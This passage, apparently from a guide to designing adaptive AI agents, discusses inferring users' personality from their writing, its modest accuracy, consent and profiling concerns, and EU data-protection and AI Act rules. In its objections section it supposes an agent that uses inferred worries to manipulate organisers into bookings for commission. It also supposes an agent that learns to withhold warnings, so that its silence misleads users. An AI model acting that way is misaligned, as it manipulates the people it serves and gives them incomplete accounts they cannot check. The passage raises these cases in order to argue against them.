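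Learning that an organiser wants prices in a table is different from estimating that she is neurotic. To estimate traits from text, researchers usually collect writing from people who have taken a personality test, then train a model to predict the scores from the words. In a simple version, each word or phrase has a weight:

estimated extraversion = baseline + (weight 1 × frequency of word 1) + (weight 2 × frequency of word 2) + …

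If extraverted people in the training data wrote "party" more often, that word gets a positive weight. A newer approach is to give the text to a language model and ask what the writer is like. PsyAgent converts PersonaGym's characters to its own format by having a model read each description and, where possible, answer a personality questionnaire as that character. This works for a fictional description written to convey a personality. An email to a caterer conveys much less, and it may reveal nothing about the sender if another AI drafted it.

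Accuracy for real people is modest. The earlier research that Serapio-García and colleagues used for comparison found a correlation of 0.38 between estimates from people's posts and their questionnaire scores. Squaring this gives 0.14, so the estimates account for about 14% of the differences between people. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the share of people whom the estimate puts on the correct side of the average is

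½ + arcsin(0.38) ÷ π ≈ 62%

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. In the earlier example of personality pairing, putting 38% of users in the wrong group would remove almost all the benefit. Newer models may estimate traits better, but the estimates would have to be much better to be worth acting on.

### Four objections to inference

**Consent.** An organiser who gives an agent her emails so that it can book rooms has not agreed to let it assess her personality. Meng and Chen, who used only fictional life histories, recommend that anyone who uses personality profiles of real people get explicit consent, collect as little data as possible, and let people inspect, edit and delete what the system holds. Consent is harder to obtain at work, where an employee may not feel free to refuse.

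**Profiling.** A wrong inference about someone can affect how the agent treats them long afterwards. If the organiser writes curtly during a bad week, the agent may record her as disagreeable and become guarded with her for months. She can't correct a label she has never seen. The harm is greater if the agent shares the label, for example when a manager asks which of the organisers handles stress well. Meng and Chen warn against high-stakes judgements about real people based on generated profiles.

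Knowing what worries someone helps an agent reassure them, but it also helps the agent manipulate them into buying something. If the workshop agent earned commission from a venue, it could tell an anxious organiser that only one date was left and a sociable one that everyone else was booking there. Both messages might be true, but the organisers would have no way of knowing that the agent chose each argument for its effect on them.

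**Reinforced habits.** An agent that learns from what people do may strengthen the habits that hurt them. Suppose the agent becomes 10% less likely to give a warning each time the organiser dismisses one. After ten dismissals, the probability of a warning has fallen to

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

of its original level. If the ten warnings were false alarms, that is an improvement. If she was simply in a hurry, the agent has learned to keep quiet with the person who most needs to hear it. It can't tell the difference from the dismissals alone, and has to check whether the warnings were right. Learning from users' trust has the same weakness, since people trust a model more when it shares their opinions.

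Teams can avoid much of this by storing preferences instead of traits. "Wants the total cost first" is easier to get right than "low in openness", and the user can read it and disagree. The agent can also ask before it adapts: "You've cut my last five summaries to three lines. Shall I keep them that short?" If the organiser says yes, the agent's inference becomes a setting she knows about and can undo.

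### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their preferences, reliability or behaviour. An agent that estimates an organiser's traits from her emails is therefore profiling her. The company needs a legal basis for this, such as consent. It must tell her what it does with her data, give her a copy if she asks, and correct mistakes. If it relies on its legitimate interests instead of consent, she has a right to object.

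Much stricter rules apply to some inferences, such as those about health. An agent that goes from noting that a user "worries about details" to concluding that the user "has an anxiety disorder" is handling specially protected information. The regulation also limits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. A change of tone is unlikely to count as one, but rejecting a job applicant would.

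Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that uses deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Ordinary flattery, or a misleading remark about the last free date, may cause too little harm for the ban to apply, so a team that does no more than obey the law could still build an agent that manipulates its users.

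Employers also may not use AI to infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit this ban to inferences from biometric data, which include face, voice and typing rhythm. A workshop agent that detects stress in an employee's voice would break the rule. Detecting it in the wording of an email would not, although data-protection law still covers the email. The Act also classes as high-risk any system meant to allocate work according to people's personal traits, so reusing an agent's notes about staff for that purpose could make the system high-risk.

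Since August 2026, the Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. That duty doesn't cover telling them that the AI has adapted its manner to them, so that disclosure is voluntary.

### When an agent should stay the same

Users learn to interpret an agent's behaviour. If the workshop agent has reported every shortfall for a month, an organiser can reasonably take its silence to mean that the room is big enough. If the agent then decides that she prefers fewer interruptions and reports less, its silence no longer means this, and she has no way of knowing. Adaptation can damage warranted trust in this way even if the user would have liked every change.

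An agent that never adapts also causes problems. People learn to ignore an agent that is as cautious about name badges as it is about deposits. Designers can avoid this by keeping the rules constant and letting the behaviour vary. An agent that always checks more carefully when a mistake would do more harm is consistent, even though it acts differently from one task to the next. A team can tell adaptation from drift by asking whether they could have predicted the change from a written rule.

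That test also limits how much freedom to offer, because a team can only vouch for versions it has tested. Eight sliders with five levels each allow 390,625 combinations. ChatGPT's seven personalities and four characteristics with three levels each allow 567. A team with a small budget might offer three presets and two task frames, and run its full set of tests on all six versions.

Whatever the method of adaptation, the agent should stay the same in these cases.

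1. **Facts and doubts.** Every user gets the same figures, sources and statements of uncertainty. A setting may change their wording or order.
2. **Serious warnings.** The user can make a warning shorter or blunter, but no setting or inference can remove it if the harm would be hard to undo.
3. **Pressure without evidence.** Annoyance or flattery is no reason to check less.
4. **Steps that can't be reversed.** Once a payment or a live deployment has begun, the agent keeps its current settings until the step is complete.
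5. **Signs of distress.** The agent can respond kindly to someone who is upset, but should not save a lasting conclusion about their personality.
6. **Shared work.** In a group conversation, the agent uses its default manner. One person's private preferences should not change what colleagues see, or reveal anything about that person.
7. **Changes that mainly benefit the company.** If a new manner would raise sales or time spent without helping the user, the agent should keep the old one.
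8. **Changes nobody can trace.** If the system can't record what changed, when and why, the user can't reverse it and the team can't test it.
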